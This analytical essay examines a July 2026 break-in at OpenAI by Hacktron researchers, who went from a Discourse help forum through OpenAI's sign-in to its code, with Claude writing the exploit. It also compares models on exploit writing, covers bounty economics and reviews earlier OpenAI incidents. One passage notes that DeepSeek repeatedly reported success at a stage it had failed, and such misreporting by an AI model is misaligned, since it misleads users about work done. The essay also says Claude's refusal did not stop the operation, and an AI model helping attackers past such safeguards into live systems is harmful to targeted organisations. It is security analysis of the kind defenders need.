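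Much of the press treated the case as a demonstration of AI's power. *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* (Collins, 2026) reported that the release of Opus 5 "changed everything" for the researchers. Bradbury presented the case as a sign of how quickly AI is making sophisticated hacking easier. CBS News focused more on the target and said the break-in showed how vulnerable the leading labs are.

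Trent argues that focusing on AI distracts from an ordinary failure at OpenAI. In his view, a login to a public forum should never have been able to open an employee's ChatGPT account, let alone the company's code, and a competent security programme would have kept the forum separate from both. He accepts that turning a known kind of flaw into a working exploit has become far easier, but he objects to the conclusion that AI can now break into labs by itself.

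One way to compare these explanations is to take away one element at a time and ask how far the researchers would have got.

Without the sign-in flaw, Hacktron would have got no further than the forum, however capable Opus 5 was. This strongly supports Trent's view. The libheif flaw was easier to replace, if Hacktron is right that breaking into another service that used OpenAI's sign-in would have worked as well. HEIF Heist suggests that a capable team with AI models would have had a fair chance of doing that.

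Without Opus 5, the researchers would still have had a known flaw and half an exploit. They might well have finished the exploit within days, since Pedhapati had finished the Chrome exploit by helping a weaker model for twenty hours.

Without AI, Hacktron's team would have had less time to spare. Trent says this sort of work used to take a specialist several weeks. Debian fixed libheif sixteen days after Hacktron started on the image uploads, so a slower effort might have produced an exploit that no longer worked. But a team that began when the flaw became public in May would have had 81 days before the fix. Jaiswal has hunted for flaws since 2016 and has earned bounties of $115,000 and $50,000 for running code on Meta's and Apple's servers, and people like him could probably have done this without AI.

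It is less clear that the researchers would have tried without Claude. When they chose the forum, they were only guessing that it would lead anywhere. Testing a guess is easier to justify when it takes a night of a model's time instead of several weeks of a specialist's. I think AI made the most difference by making an unlikely idea worth trying. Labs should therefore expect outsiders to test many more of their unimportant-looking systems than before.

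Hacktron's access to OpenAI's code would not have happened without the researchers, because Claude did not choose the target or suspect the sign-in system. This is not a general limit on AI, since OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face the same month without a person directing them to.

Trent is right about why the intruders reached OpenAI's code and that OpenAI could have prevented it. He is less convincing when he treats the lesson as an old one. The sign-in flaw was just as serious before July, but an attacker first needed control of a service that accepted OpenAI logins, and gaining that control used to be slow and expensive. Large companies always have flaws they don't know about. They have been protected partly by how hard those flaws are to reach, and models like Opus 5 are removing that protection.

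### What Anthropic could have prevented

Anthropic would have had trouble stopping its models from helping, because the most useful requests looked like ordinary defensive work. People who maintain servers have good reason to ask whether an installed library lacks security fixes. Blocking such requests would leave defenders worse off, and Debian's maintainers could have used this kind of help in May.

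Writing an exploit is more suspicious, but security firms often do it to show customers that a flaw is real. Anthropic could limit exploit writing to customers whose identity and work it has checked. That would keep out some criminals, but it would probably have let Hacktron through, since the firm already had access to the version of Opus 4.8 for security professionals.

An attack on a live system is the clearest case for a model to refuse. Claude did at first refuse to write an exploit for use against someone else's live system, but that did not stop the operation. A model has only the information its user provides, so it has trouble telling a practice target from a real one. Anthropic also had no control over the final steps, in which the researchers used OpenAI's sign-in system and Codex.

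People could also have turned to other models if Claude had been stricter. Jaiswal wanted to know how well they would do, partly because he thought that restrictions and government controls made it unwise to depend on the leading American ones. He gave five models the PostHog problem, divided into five stages from corrupting the browser's memory to running code on the server. Opus 4.8 completed it, as did Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok was the fastest, at about an hour and a half, and needed no hints.

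The other three models were open-weight models from Chinese companies. Kimi 2.7 finished the first stage in about twenty minutes and the next two within an hour. Kimi and GLM 5.2 got as far as the fourth stage, escaping the browser's sandbox, though GLM needed a hint to complete the first. DeepSeek v4 pro could not complete even the first stage under normal settings, and repeatedly reported success at the fourth when it had failed. None of the three completed the last stage, even with hints. Opus 4.6 had also got stuck there, and Jaiswal guesses that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones on this kind of work.

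That estimate rests on one exploit, a few models and the judgment of the person giving the hints. If it is roughly right, and if it also applies to Opus 5, an open-weight model able to do what Opus 5 did in July would have appeared around late November 2026. Anthropic's safeguards could then have delayed attackers by a few months if they had no other option. The delay would be useful if defenders used the time to install fixes, but attackers in July had other options, including Grok.

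The delay may be close to zero for finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. Jaiswal reports that in a separate test of Fider, a program for collecting customer feedback, DeepSeek found 8 of 15 flaws and Opus 4.8 found 6. PentesterLab (2026) describes how Winfunc used two GLM models to find six flaws in NGINX, a widely used web server. It adds that the software built around the model, which used to need detailed instructions on where to look, seems to matter much less than it did a few months earlier. Software of this kind was also part of the human contribution at Hacktron.

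Cheap models can also be good at finding flaws. Hacktron's *why mythos doesnt matter for us* compares how often different models found two particular flaws. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash, a small model, found one in nine of ten attempts and the other in all ten, at an average cost of about $3.70. Opus 4.6 found the first in all seven attempts and the second in five of seven, and cost about $79. Flash also reported about 264 findings on average, so a person or another program still had to work out which were real. A lab could have afforded a daily check of its own forum for missing fixes.

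## What the access was worth and how OpenAI responded

Hacktron spent less than $3,000 on tokens to break into OpenAI, and OpenAI paid it $6,500. Several commenters thought the access was worth far more than either sum. Whether they are right depends on what an intruder could have taken and who could have used it.

### What an intruder could have taken

The Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources said that the repository held OpenAI's algorithmic secrets but no model weights. According to 张, they called these methods key to making OpenAI's models faster and more efficient. The absence of weights is easy to believe because GitHub refuses ordinary files larger than 100 megabytes, so someone would have to split a two-terabyte model into 20,000 pieces to store it there. Companies also usually keep weights in separate storage, close to the machines that run the models.

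An intruder who can only read the code can learn OpenAI's methods from it. They can also search it for undiscovered flaws, passwords that engineers left there by mistake, and clues about where the company keeps other things, including the weights. That search requires no chips or knowledge of machine learning, so the code is useful to criminals as well as rival labs.

Proposing a change goes a step further, and it can be dangerous even before anyone reviews it. Many companies automatically test each pull request when it arrives, which often means running the proposed code on a company machine. If that machine holds passwords or can reach other internal systems, an intruder may be able to exploit them even if a reviewer later rejects the change. Careful companies run these tests on isolated machines that hold nothing valuable. Hacktron edited only a documentation file, so we can't tell from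 its pull request how OpenAI handles this risk.

An intruder could do the most harm by getting a reviewer to accept a change, because OpenAI would then run the intruder's code, perhaps inside ChatGPT or in the systems that train its models. This is also the most likely route from the repository to the weights, since code running on the machines that hold the weights could copy them. But the change would have to reach those machines, and the intruder would then have to move terabytes of data out unnoticed. Hacktron's researchers only read a little code and proposed one edit, so they were still several steps from the weights.

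An intruder might also have reached Slack and email, if the employee had connected them. On some questions, a competitor might learn more from Slack than from the code, because code records the methods a lab uses, while its engineers also discuss the ones that failed. Knowing what not to try could save a rival months of expensive experiments.

OpenAI's customers were also at risk. The forum attracts developers, who have more reason than most people to connect Codex to their employers' code. rootxharsh and colleagues say that anyone who signed in there could have lost control of their ChatGPT and Codex accounts the same way the staff did. An intruder could therefore have used the forum to get into many companies' repositories, and those companies could have done little to prevent it except forbid the connection to Codex. A criminal gang might well have wanted this access more than OpenAI's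 training methods, since it already knows how to make money from fraud and extortion.

### What a buyer would have paid

The commentator Theo Jaffee claimed that a buyer would have paid vastly more for the access than OpenAI did. A lab's stolen code has no public price, but a rough calculation shows what the price would depend on.

Suppose a rival company spends $1 billion a year on training, and OpenAI's code contains a method that would cut this by 10%. The rival would save $100 million a year for as long as the method was better than what it would have had anyway. If its own researchers would have found the method after six months, the theft is worth at most $50 million. If its engineers need the first three of those months to understand the code and adapt it to their own machines, the theft is worth $25 million, nearly 4,000 times the bounty. On the same assumptions, a company with a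 training budget of $10 million would save $250,000, or 38 times the bounty, and someone with no chips would save nothing.

These figures are invented, and the code might contain no methods that are new to the rival, or several. But the figures suggest that the value depends mostly on the buyer's own chips and staff, and that it falls quickly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes in his August 2026 essay *The Defender's Window* that open-weight models are only a few months behind the leading ones in cyber capabilities. Jaiswal's estimate from his PostHog test is similar, at about four months. If other companies can catch up that fast by themselves, much of what OpenAI knows will soon lose its commercial value. But a rival can reach the same level by a different method, so a particular secret might stay useful for longer than the gap between models suggests.

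Selling the code would also be harder than stealing it. A buyer can't judge the code without seeing it, and has less reason to pay after seeing it. The thief could sell it to several companies, but each sale would reduce the advantage that earlier buyers had paid for. An American lab that bought it would be committing a crime and relying on its engineers to keep quiet about where the new methods came from. It could legally hire people from OpenAI instead, who could also explain how things work.

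A foreign government would have fewer of these worries, and it might also have the chips and the staff. But an intelligence service that wanted the code would probably break in itself instead of paying three strangers. According to 张, the researchers warned that highly skilled hacking teams could very probably steal AI secrets in a similar way. Pedhapati said his team's abilities don't compare with those of other attackers, and described its members as ordinary people with Claude and Codex subscriptions. That is too modest, since his company biography credits him with research that compromised 20 widely used desktop programs, including Microsoft Teams. But an intelligence service could employ many people of his ability and give them years to work.

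OpenAI itself might have been the easiest buyer to find. A thief could have demanded money for not publishing the code, and would not have needed to prove the code's quality to the company that wrote it.

Jaffee is probably right about the difference in size, at least for a buyer with a large training budget. But Hacktron did not necessarily give up millions of dollars. The researchers had a few hours of access, which OpenAI could cancel at any moment. To sell the code, they would have had to copy it, get it out through Codex unnoticed, and find a buyer, and they would likely have gone to prison if they failed.

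Other commentators were more concerned with how many people could now gain this kind of access. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security company Abundant Security, reviewed Hacktron's report. According to 张, he said that software everywhere is full of flaws, and that until last year only a few thousand experts could find them. AI agents are now giving less skilled people the same ability. The security company ThreatDown found criminals charging as little as $800 for access to accounts like the ones Hacktron used.

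That price is four times the $200 a month that Fredrikson said would be enough. People who pay it presumably want anonymity, or the wider permissions that AI companies give to vetted security professionals. If so, vetting has made the tools more expensive for criminals but has not kept criminals from using them. An extra $600 a month would hardly deter a buyer who had a use for OpenAI's code.

The theft of methods also matters for AI policy, because a pause in AI development is less useful if methods can be stolen during it. 张 writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had joined other technology executives the previous Saturday in calling for such a pause, because companies could not keep AI development safely under control at its current speed. A lab might stop using a technique it considered too dangerous while a thief sold the technique to a company that had not agreed to stop.

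### The award and its limits

OpenAI's $6,500 was for the sign-in flaw alone. The company's rules excluded the forum from testing, so OpenAI wrote that the money recognised "the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". The exploit that opened the forum took most of the researchers' two days and nearly all of their tokens, but OpenAI paid nothing for it.

The award was poor payment for the work, covering roughly half of the estimated $12,000 for the researchers' time. It was also low by the standards of other companies, including some that have paid Hacktron's own people.

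| Payment | Amount | Multiple of $6,500 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to Hacktron, earlier flaw in the Atlas browser | $5,000 | 0.8 |
| Facebook account takeover found by Youssef Sammouda | $44,625 | 6.9 |
| Apple to Jaiswal, for running code on a server | $50,000 | 7.7 |
| Meta to Jaiswal, for running code on a server | $115,000 | 17.7 |
| Vercel to Pedhapati's team, for several ways past a firewall | $170,000 | 26.2 |

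These comparisons are a better way to judge the award than the price of stolen code. A bounty has to persuade honest researchers to look for flaws in OpenAI's systems when other companies also pay for them. It doesn't have to outbid criminals, since most researchers wouldn't sell to them at any price. The amounts in the table are partly a selection of famous successes, and Jaiswal's and Sammouda's flaws were presumably within the scope of the programmes that paid for them. Even so, Sammouda's result was an account takeover, much like the part of Hacktron's chain that OpenAI agreed to reward.

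OpenAI could have paid more under its existing rules. It set a $100,000 ceiling for exceptional findings in its March 2025 post *Security on the path to AGI*, and Hacktron received 6.5% of that. OpenAI may have judged that a badly configured token was an ordinary flaw, with serious consequences only through the forbidden half of the attack.

OpenAI has good reasons for the exclusion. Discourse owns the forum's servers and runs its own bounty programme, and OpenAI has no right to invite people to attack another company's machines. If OpenAI had paid generously for the full chain, other researchers might have concluded that breaking into a supplier is acceptable if it leads to OpenAI. OpenAI could also have refused to pay at all, but that would have discouraged the next person from reporting something similar.

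But the exclusion also hid a flaw of OpenAI's own. A researcher who obeyed the rules would probably never have seen one of the forum's tokens, and so could not have discovered that it also worked on ChatGPT. That left attackers, who ignore the rules, most likely to find the flaw. OpenAI could have avoided this by setting up a copy of the forum with invented accounts and inviting researchers to assume an intruder already controlled it. They could then have tested what the tokens gave access to without touching Discourse's servers or a real employee's account.

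OpenAI already had some warning that a forum could lead to GitHub. In *Pwning OpenAI Atlas*, Pedhapati and sudi describe an earlier flaw in the company's web browser, which has a built-in AI agent. Atlas let every page on OpenAI's own sites control the browser. The researchers spent several days looking for a weak page on those sites and found one on another OpenAI forum. If an Atlas user visited a page the attackers had prepared, the attackers could watch the addresses of all that person's open tabs. Some services put a temporary login code in the address when a user connects two accounts, and one of the codes the researchers captured was for linking GitHub to ChatGPT.

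OpenAI fixed Atlas and paid $5,000. That fix could not have prevented the July flaw, which had a different cause. In both cases, though, OpenAI trusted a minor site as much as its main products, and an intruder could use that trust to reach code on GitHub. Pedhapati and sudi noted that the same approach would work on other connectors. After that report, it would have been reasonable for OpenAI to check what else its forums could give access to.

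### Brockman's essay

Brockman's essay appeared after OpenAI fixed the sign-in flaw on 25 July and before Hacktron published on 13 September. He gives the Hugging Face incident as his reason for writing and does not mention Hacktron. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* also presents the measures in his essay as a response to that incident.

Several passages nonetheless fit the July flaw closely. Brockman says that OpenAI uses its models to search its own systems for "overly privileged identities, or unintentional trust boundaries". A trust boundary is the line between systems that trust each other and systems that don't. The forum's tokens seem to fit both descriptions. He also advises companies to start testing with public internet services and login systems, and the forum's OpenAI sign-in was both. The resemblance is weak evidence that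 he had Hacktron's report in mind, because a security chief could have given this standard advice in any year.

Brockman had good reason to leave out the details, because other companies were still exposed to the libheif flaw. The lesson from OpenAI's half of the problem was safer to share. He could have told companies to check whether a token issued to one outside service also gives access to another, without naming Discourse or the image library. He ends by asking AI labs and other companies to share "validated findings, fixes, and practical playbooks", and OpenAI had a validated finding that would have helped them.

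Brockman also writes that OpenAI is designing its systems so that a catastrophe would require several independent controls to fail at once. OpenAI was some way from that goal in July, when one badly configured token was enough to get an intruder from the forum to the code.

Brockman's main argument is that AI will help defenders more than attackers if defenders act quickly. He tested this on his personal website, a simple site with few places to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Hacktron also used in its later research, found 13 problems in about 15 minutes. One let strangers send email that appeared to come from him. Brockman thought many were probably harmless alone but could be useful to an attacker in combination. He then asked the model to fix them, which took about an hour.

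The example illustrates well the kind of neglected detail that nobody has time to check, but Brockman owned the whole website and could approve every repair himself. A model at OpenAI could have found that the libheif fix was missing, as Claude did, but somebody would still have had to persuade another organisation to make the repair. The advantage Brockman describes belongs mainly to defenders who control the software they depend on, and few companies control all of it.

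He also thinks the advantage is temporary. He expected a new open-weight model at the end of August to make attacks considerably more common. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* uses a link in the essay to identify the model as GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese lab Zhipu. OpenAI's and Anthropic's customer checks would not apply to its users.

### The code red

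OpenAI ran a much larger version of Brockman's website test on its own systems. *The defender’s window is closing* describes an internal "code red" at OpenAI in which more than 250 people worked through hundreds of systems. This grew into what the company calls the Defense Factory. AI models investigate each possible flaw reported, test whether an attacker could use it, and combine duplicate reports. The system then finds the team responsible, gives its reviewers a tested fix, and checks again after they install it.

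Finding the team responsible for a flaw would have mattered in July, because the missing libheif fix passed through several organisations that each had some reason to think it was another's concern. The Defense Factory can assign an OpenAI flaw to an OpenAI team, but it can't give Debian's maintainers a deadline. So for flaws in other people's software, OpenAI would need someone whose job is to limit what those flaws can reach.

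OpenAI attributes the code red to new model capabilities that allowed it to examine its systems more deeply. 张, following the Journal, gives a different reason for what may be the same effort. In this account, the Hugging Face incident and Hacktron's break-in, about two weeks apart, led OpenAI to move a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work. Brockman said the resulting review had found several serious problems, which OpenAI had fixed. He did not describe them, so it's unclear whether any resembled the sign-in flaw.

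The two explanations are compatible. Better models let OpenAI search its systems, and two incidents in one month gave it a strong motive to do so. But companies prefer to describe their reforms as foresight, so OpenAI had less reason to advertise the Journal's version. 张 also connects both incidents with OpenAI's decision, in the week of the Journal's article, to disclose earlier security incidents and adopt a new disclosure policy. OpenAI had little to gain by keeping quiet, since Hacktron had published its account a few days before and the Journal was about to publish its own.

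### What changed in November

OpenAI made three more announcements in the first week of November. On 2 November it said it was preparing its next internal security sprint, a short period of concentrated testing, with the security company Cathedral. Cathedral's researchers will work with OpenAI's staff and use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in the company's defences. In the announcement, Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, says OpenAI is setting "an important example", though a contractor can be expected to praise its client. The sprint continues the code red work, and OpenAI does not connect the sprint with Hacktron.

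OpenAI raised its bounties at the same time. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that critical flaws in the company's main products, such as ChatGPT and Codex, can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, 4.6 times the $6,500 that Hacktron received. The base award for exceptional critical findings is still $100,000 (15 times Hacktron's award), as it was in 2025, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000 (26 times). Rewards for ordinary reports rose more. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, and a $6,500 award that grew at the same rate would exceed $26,000.

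Hacktron does not appear to have received the difference. OpenAI promised to top up bounties it had awarded in the 30 days before its 2 November announcement, but it had paid Hacktron 62 days before. The new ranges also apply to reports for which OpenAI had not yet made an award, but it had closed Hacktron's report in September. The cut-off is an ordinary administrative rule, and there is no sign that OpenAI chose it to exclude Hacktron.

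OpenAI says the increase is meant to encourage independent researchers, and Pogorelec does not connect it with July. The increase would still have made the company's treatment of Hacktron look better. The new scheme also pays a multiplier for good reports, and OpenAI says a reliable demonstration should show when an attacker can use a flaw and what the effects would be. A researcher who wants the larger payment therefore has a reason to enter a real employee's account, as Hacktron did that Saturday after its first report. OpenAI would need to say clearly where a demonstration should stop, and a test account with access to a dummy repository would give researchers a safe place to stop.

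The changes Pogorelec describes concern prices and bonuses, but higher prices alone would not have brought the forum into scope. The last of the three announcements comes closer to addressing that problem. On 6 November OpenAI announced that Hacktron would test the security of connections between OpenAI's systems and outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). EconoTimes treats this as separate from the Cathedral sprint.

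OpenAI hired Hacktron 104 days after the break-in to examine the kind of connection Hacktron had used. Of the steps OpenAI took after repairing the flaw, this one has the clearest link to the break-in. It is an admission of sorts that OpenAI's bounty programme had left these connections poorly tested. The work could cover which services a login token opens, how long the token lasts, and what permissions Codex requests when an employee connects it to GitHub. OpenAI still can't authorise an attack on Discourse's or Slack's servers, so Hacktron would need those companies' consent to test their side.

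This kind of testing also has to continue after the first round. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1% on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, and that GPT-6 Cyber scored 16.4 percentage points higher, or 48.5%. The best model in the results published in May scored 17%. The test conditions may have differed, but if the improvement is close to that large, a connection that withstood an attack in the summer might not in the winter. OpenAI gives approved security companies access to its cyber models, so some defenders will have the same tools.

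Hacktron has benefited from the case. Its website now has a banner advertising its partnership with OpenAI, and if OpenAI pays for the work, the contract could easily be worth more than the bounty. In their original post, rootxharsh and colleagues tell readers that any application accepting certain image formats is very likely to have the libheif problem, and invite them to write to the company for help. The warning may well be accurate, since HEIF Heist found the library in many products, but Hacktron earns more if more companies are worried.

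In September, Hacktron was an outsider with every reason to make OpenAI's failure sound serious. The partnership now gives it a reason to keep OpenAI satisfied, and security contractors usually need a client's permission before they publish what they find. OpenAI may be safer because Hacktron is testing these connections with its consent, but if the researchers find another route from a minor website to the company's code, the public may not hear about it.

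## Earlier break-ins and code exposures at OpenAI

Early in 2023, an intruder copied details of OpenAI's technology from staff conversations. OpenAI kept the break-in to itself, and the public learned of it from a newspaper in July 2024. When malicious software stole credentials from some of its repositories in May 2026, the company announced it within two days. A few months before that, security researchers had found a way to steal the tokens that Codex uses to reach GitHub. None of these cases involved the public help forum or the login flaw that Hacktron used, so fixing those two problems would not have prevented them.

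### The staff forum, 2023

The 2023 intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems, including a forum where employees discussed the company's latest work. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times article that revealed the intrusion, relies on two anonymous people who knew about it. They said the intruder never reached the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models. The Times did not report how the intruder got in or how OpenAI noticed.

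OpenAI's executives informed the board and told employees about the intrusion at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. They decided against a public announcement because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not consider the intrusion a national security threat, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They did not tell the FBI or other law enforcement.

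The belief about the intruder is the weaker of these reasons. A private individual can sell stolen designs to a government, and the FBI was better placed than OpenAI to identify the intruder. If someone without a state's resources could read these discussions, an intelligence service presumably could have too.

The decision looked more reasonable then than it does now. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in June 2024 that society would probably not suffer great harm if somebody else obtained her company's latest technology. Studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others had recently found that AI was not much more dangerous than a search engine.

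Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, was much more worried. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises his account from a podcast interview. He had written a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to protect model weights or key algorithmic secrets from foreign actors. The few colleagues and leaders who read it mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. He says the leadership was very unhappy about this and that HR gave him a formal warning. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* relays his claim that HR called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

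OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He had shared a planning document with outside researchers, and the company said it contained sensitive information, which he denies. He also says OpenAI told him it was firing him, rather than giving him another warning, because of the security memo. Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation". The Times treats the incident he mentioned as the forum intrusion, though the dates fit only loosely, because Transformer puts his dismissal several months after the warning, but it came about a year after the April staff meeting.

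Aschenbrenner's criticism of OpenAI's security doesn't depend on why he lost his job. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security at the time, replied that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. That may be true, but Hacktron's three researchers reached OpenAI's internal code in less than three days in July 2026, and Aschenbrenner had been worried about governments, which can do much more than three researchers can.

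OpenAI was more open about another attack later in 2024, which it disclosed itself. A suspected Chinese group called SweetSpecter had posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malware to OpenAI's staff, as Fortune (2024) reported that October. The malware could have taken screenshots and copied data, but OpenAI's filters stopped the emails before they reached anyone's work inbox. A failed attack is much easier to announce than a successful one, so the disclosure is only weak evidence that OpenAI would have handled the 2023 intrusion differently by then.

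### The TanStack attack, May 2026

TanStack is a collection of free components for building web applications. Developers install it from npm, a public store of JavaScript software, and usually trust packages with familiar names. On 11 May 2026, attackers exploited that trust to gain access to computers at many companies, including OpenAI.

InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises the project's own account. The attackers had opened a harmless-looking pull request the day before. TanStack's automated checks ran code from it with more permission than a stranger's code should have, which let the attackers leave altered files in a cache that the checks share with the release process. When the maintainers later merged unrelated changes, the release process loaded those files. The attackers' code then used TanStack's own npm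 permission to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. The attackers did not have to steal an npm password or persuade a reviewer to accept their change.

Installing one of these versions also ran the malware, which searched the computer for GitHub, npm and cloud service login details and sent them to the attackers. If the victim maintained npm packages, the malware tried to infect those too. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP and reports more than 170 compromised packages that day in npm and PyPI, a similar store for Python.

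OpenAI gave its account on 13 May in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The malware had affected two employees' devices, through which the attackers got into "a limited subset" of the internal repositories those employees could use. OpenAI did not say how many. It confirmed that the attackers had taken "only limited credential material" from the repositories, and no other information or code. It found no evidence that they had reached user data, the production systems that serve customers, or its intellectual property, or that they had altered its software. It said customers' passwords and API keys, which let programs use OpenAI's models, were also safe.

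These assurances are plausible, because the malware's purpose was to collect credentials. But some of the affected repositories also held signing certificates, which prove to a computer or phone that an app comes from OpenAI. A thief could use one to disguise malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI did not say clearly whether the attackers had copied any. It called replacing them a precaution, but in the same statement listed its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android as "impacted". Mac users had until 12 June to install newly signed versions. In the meantime, OpenAI had arranged for Apple's security checks to block, by default, any new app signed with the old certificate.

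The need for an update may also partly explain why OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly, since it could hardly ask every Mac user to install one without giving a reason. Customers did not have to do anything after the 2023 intrusion, so OpenAI could stay silent about it.

OpenAI had been affected by a very similar attack six weeks earlier. On 31 March, attackers took over the npm account of the maintainer of Axios, a tool that programs use to exchange data over the web, and released two malicious versions. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group, according to The Hacker News (2026). The automated process that signs OpenAI's Mac apps downloaded and ran one of the malicious versions. OpenAI concluded in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the malware had probably not obtained the signing certificate, given the order of events, but replaced the certificate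 anyway. It blamed its own configuration of the process, which did not require an exact version of a component and set no minimum age for new packages.

A minimum age makes a computer wait before it installs a newly published version, which gives other people time to notice problems. OpenAI began to introduce this and other controls after the Axios attack, but it had not finished by 11 May, and the two affected devices did not have the new settings. The company says those settings would have prevented the download. It's probably right, since outside researchers spotted the TanStack packages within about 20 minutes. That speed was partly luck, because the malware accidentally broke TanStack's tests, and the project has acknowledged that it could otherwise have stayed hidden for far longer.

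A company that delays every new version also delays the fixes, and a missing fix let Hacktron into the help forum. The company can make an exception for urgent security updates, but only if developers label them as such, and libheif's developers did not. OpenAI therefore needs ways to limit the damage when it installs a new version too early or too late.

Even limited credentials can give an intruder wide access, as another victim of the same attack learned. Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, found that the attack had exposed its credentials on 11 May, and replaced what it thought was all of them. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) explains that it had missed one, which an intruder used to copy all of the company's repositories. The intruder then demanded money not to publish them, and Grafana refused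 to pay. Most of its code was already public, but the private repositories held internal tools, business contacts and operational information. Mandiant, an outside security company, investigated and found no sign that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to its users.

Grafana's intruder made the first malicious change early on 14 May and began copying repositories that afternoon. OpenAI had published its statement on 13 May, so its finding that nobody had misused the stolen credentials covered only the first two days, when Grafana would have said much the same. OpenAI replaced every credential in the affected repositories, cancelled logins, temporarily restricted the release of new code and hired outside investigators. Those were the right steps, but Grafana also believed it had replaced all its credentials, and it did not confirm until 17 May that it had dealt with the last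 one the intruder might have reached.

### The Codex token flaw

The credentials in the TanStack case were on employees' computers and in repositories. Codex also holds credentials while it works, and in December 2025 researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found a way to steal them. The flaw they reported put Codex users at risk. The researchers demonstrated it on their own repository and did not break into OpenAI.

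When somebody gives Codex a task, it starts a container, a temporary and partly isolated computing environment, and copies the repository into it. To do that, it needs the user's GitHub token and the name of the branch to copy. A branch is a separate line of work within a repository, and whoever creates it chooses its name. Codex put that name into a command without checking whether it contained further commands. Someone could therefore put commands in a branch's name, and the container would run them while it held the token.

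The user would have been unlikely to notice, because the researchers could make the branch look ordinary in Codex's interface. They could also obtain a different kind of GitHub token by asking Codex to review a pull request. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) says the problem also affected the versions of Codex that developers run on their own machines, where an attacker could use stored login details to repeat the attack.

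The stolen tokens expired quickly. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* describes how the researchers automated the attack so that a program could steal a token and use it before it expired. The same automation could steal tokens from many people working on a shared repository. An attacker first needed permission to create a branch there, which is a real obstacle for a private repository but a smaller one for an open-source project with many contributors.

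A token's short life also protects less when the token has broad permissions, because a few minutes of access could be enough to copy a large amount of code. Codex's tokens had high permissions by default, according to SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft*. Kinnaird McQuade, BeyondTrust's chief security architect, said the flaw gave "read/write access to a victim's entire codebase", as The Hacker News (2026) reports.

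BeyondTrust reported the flaw through Bugcrowd on 16 December. hasamba, in *AI Security*, gives the fullest list of repairs: a first fix on 23 December, another on 22 January 2026, and further protection on 30 January, along with limits on what the GitHub token could reach. OpenAI made its first fix within a week but took 45 days to finish the repairs. The Hacker News dates the repair to 5 February, but that seems to be the day OpenAI rated the flaw critical and allowed BeyondTrust to publish. BeyondTrust published on 30 March, 104 days after its report.

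GitLab's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) records a related, earlier flaw that other researchers found in the command-line version of Codex. If a developer started Codex inside a malicious repository, it loaded that repository's settings without asking, and those settings could run commands on the developer's computer. In both flaws, Codex trusted part of a repository that a stranger might have written.

A different weakness in ChatGPT's newer agents for businesses meant that an employee who clicked a single malicious link could unknowingly create an agent controlled by an attacker. The agent would have the employee's access, with approval requests switched off. OpenAI had fixed this by 8 June. The Hacker News' *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link* (2026) appeared on 24 July, the day before Hacktron entered an OpenAI employee's account and gave instructions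 to Codex.

### How these routes compare with Hacktron's

| Case | Way in | Reported use of AI to get in | What the intruders or researchers obtained | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff forum, 2023 | Not public | None | Details of OpenAI's designs | About 15 months after staff did |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Poisoned software packages | None | Limited credentials | 2 days after the attack |
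| Codex flaw, December 2025 | Unchecked branch names | None | GitHub tokens, in a demonstration | 104 days after the report |
| Hacktron, July 2026 | A flaw in an image library, then OpenAI's sign-in | Claude wrote the exploit | Limited reads and one proposed change | 50 days after the first report |

Of these cases, only Hacktron's has been reported to involve using AI to get in. TeamPCP may have used a model without anyone mentioning it, but it needed one less than Hacktron did because its victims installed the malware themselves. BeyondTrust's project was long and complicated, according to SecurityWeek, but the underlying mistake was a simple failure to check a piece of text. A lab could lose code in either of these ways even if no attacker had a capable model.

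The May and July incidents both involved trusted outsiders. In May, TanStack's genuine release process delivered malicious code, and in July, Debian and Discourse passed on an old, unintentional mistake. Checking that a package came from its usual publisher would not have helped in either case. The Codex flaw was in OpenAI's own product, but it also depended on trusting a repository's other contributors. The 2023 case can't be classified this way because nobody has said how the intruder got in.

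The TanStack theft and BeyondTrust's demonstration both ended with credentials, which OpenAI or GitHub can revoke, so the main defence is to revoke them quickly, as Grafana learned. OpenAI had no way to revoke the knowledge taken by the 2023 intruder. Hacktron used a credential to get from the forum into ChatGPT, then continued to the repository.

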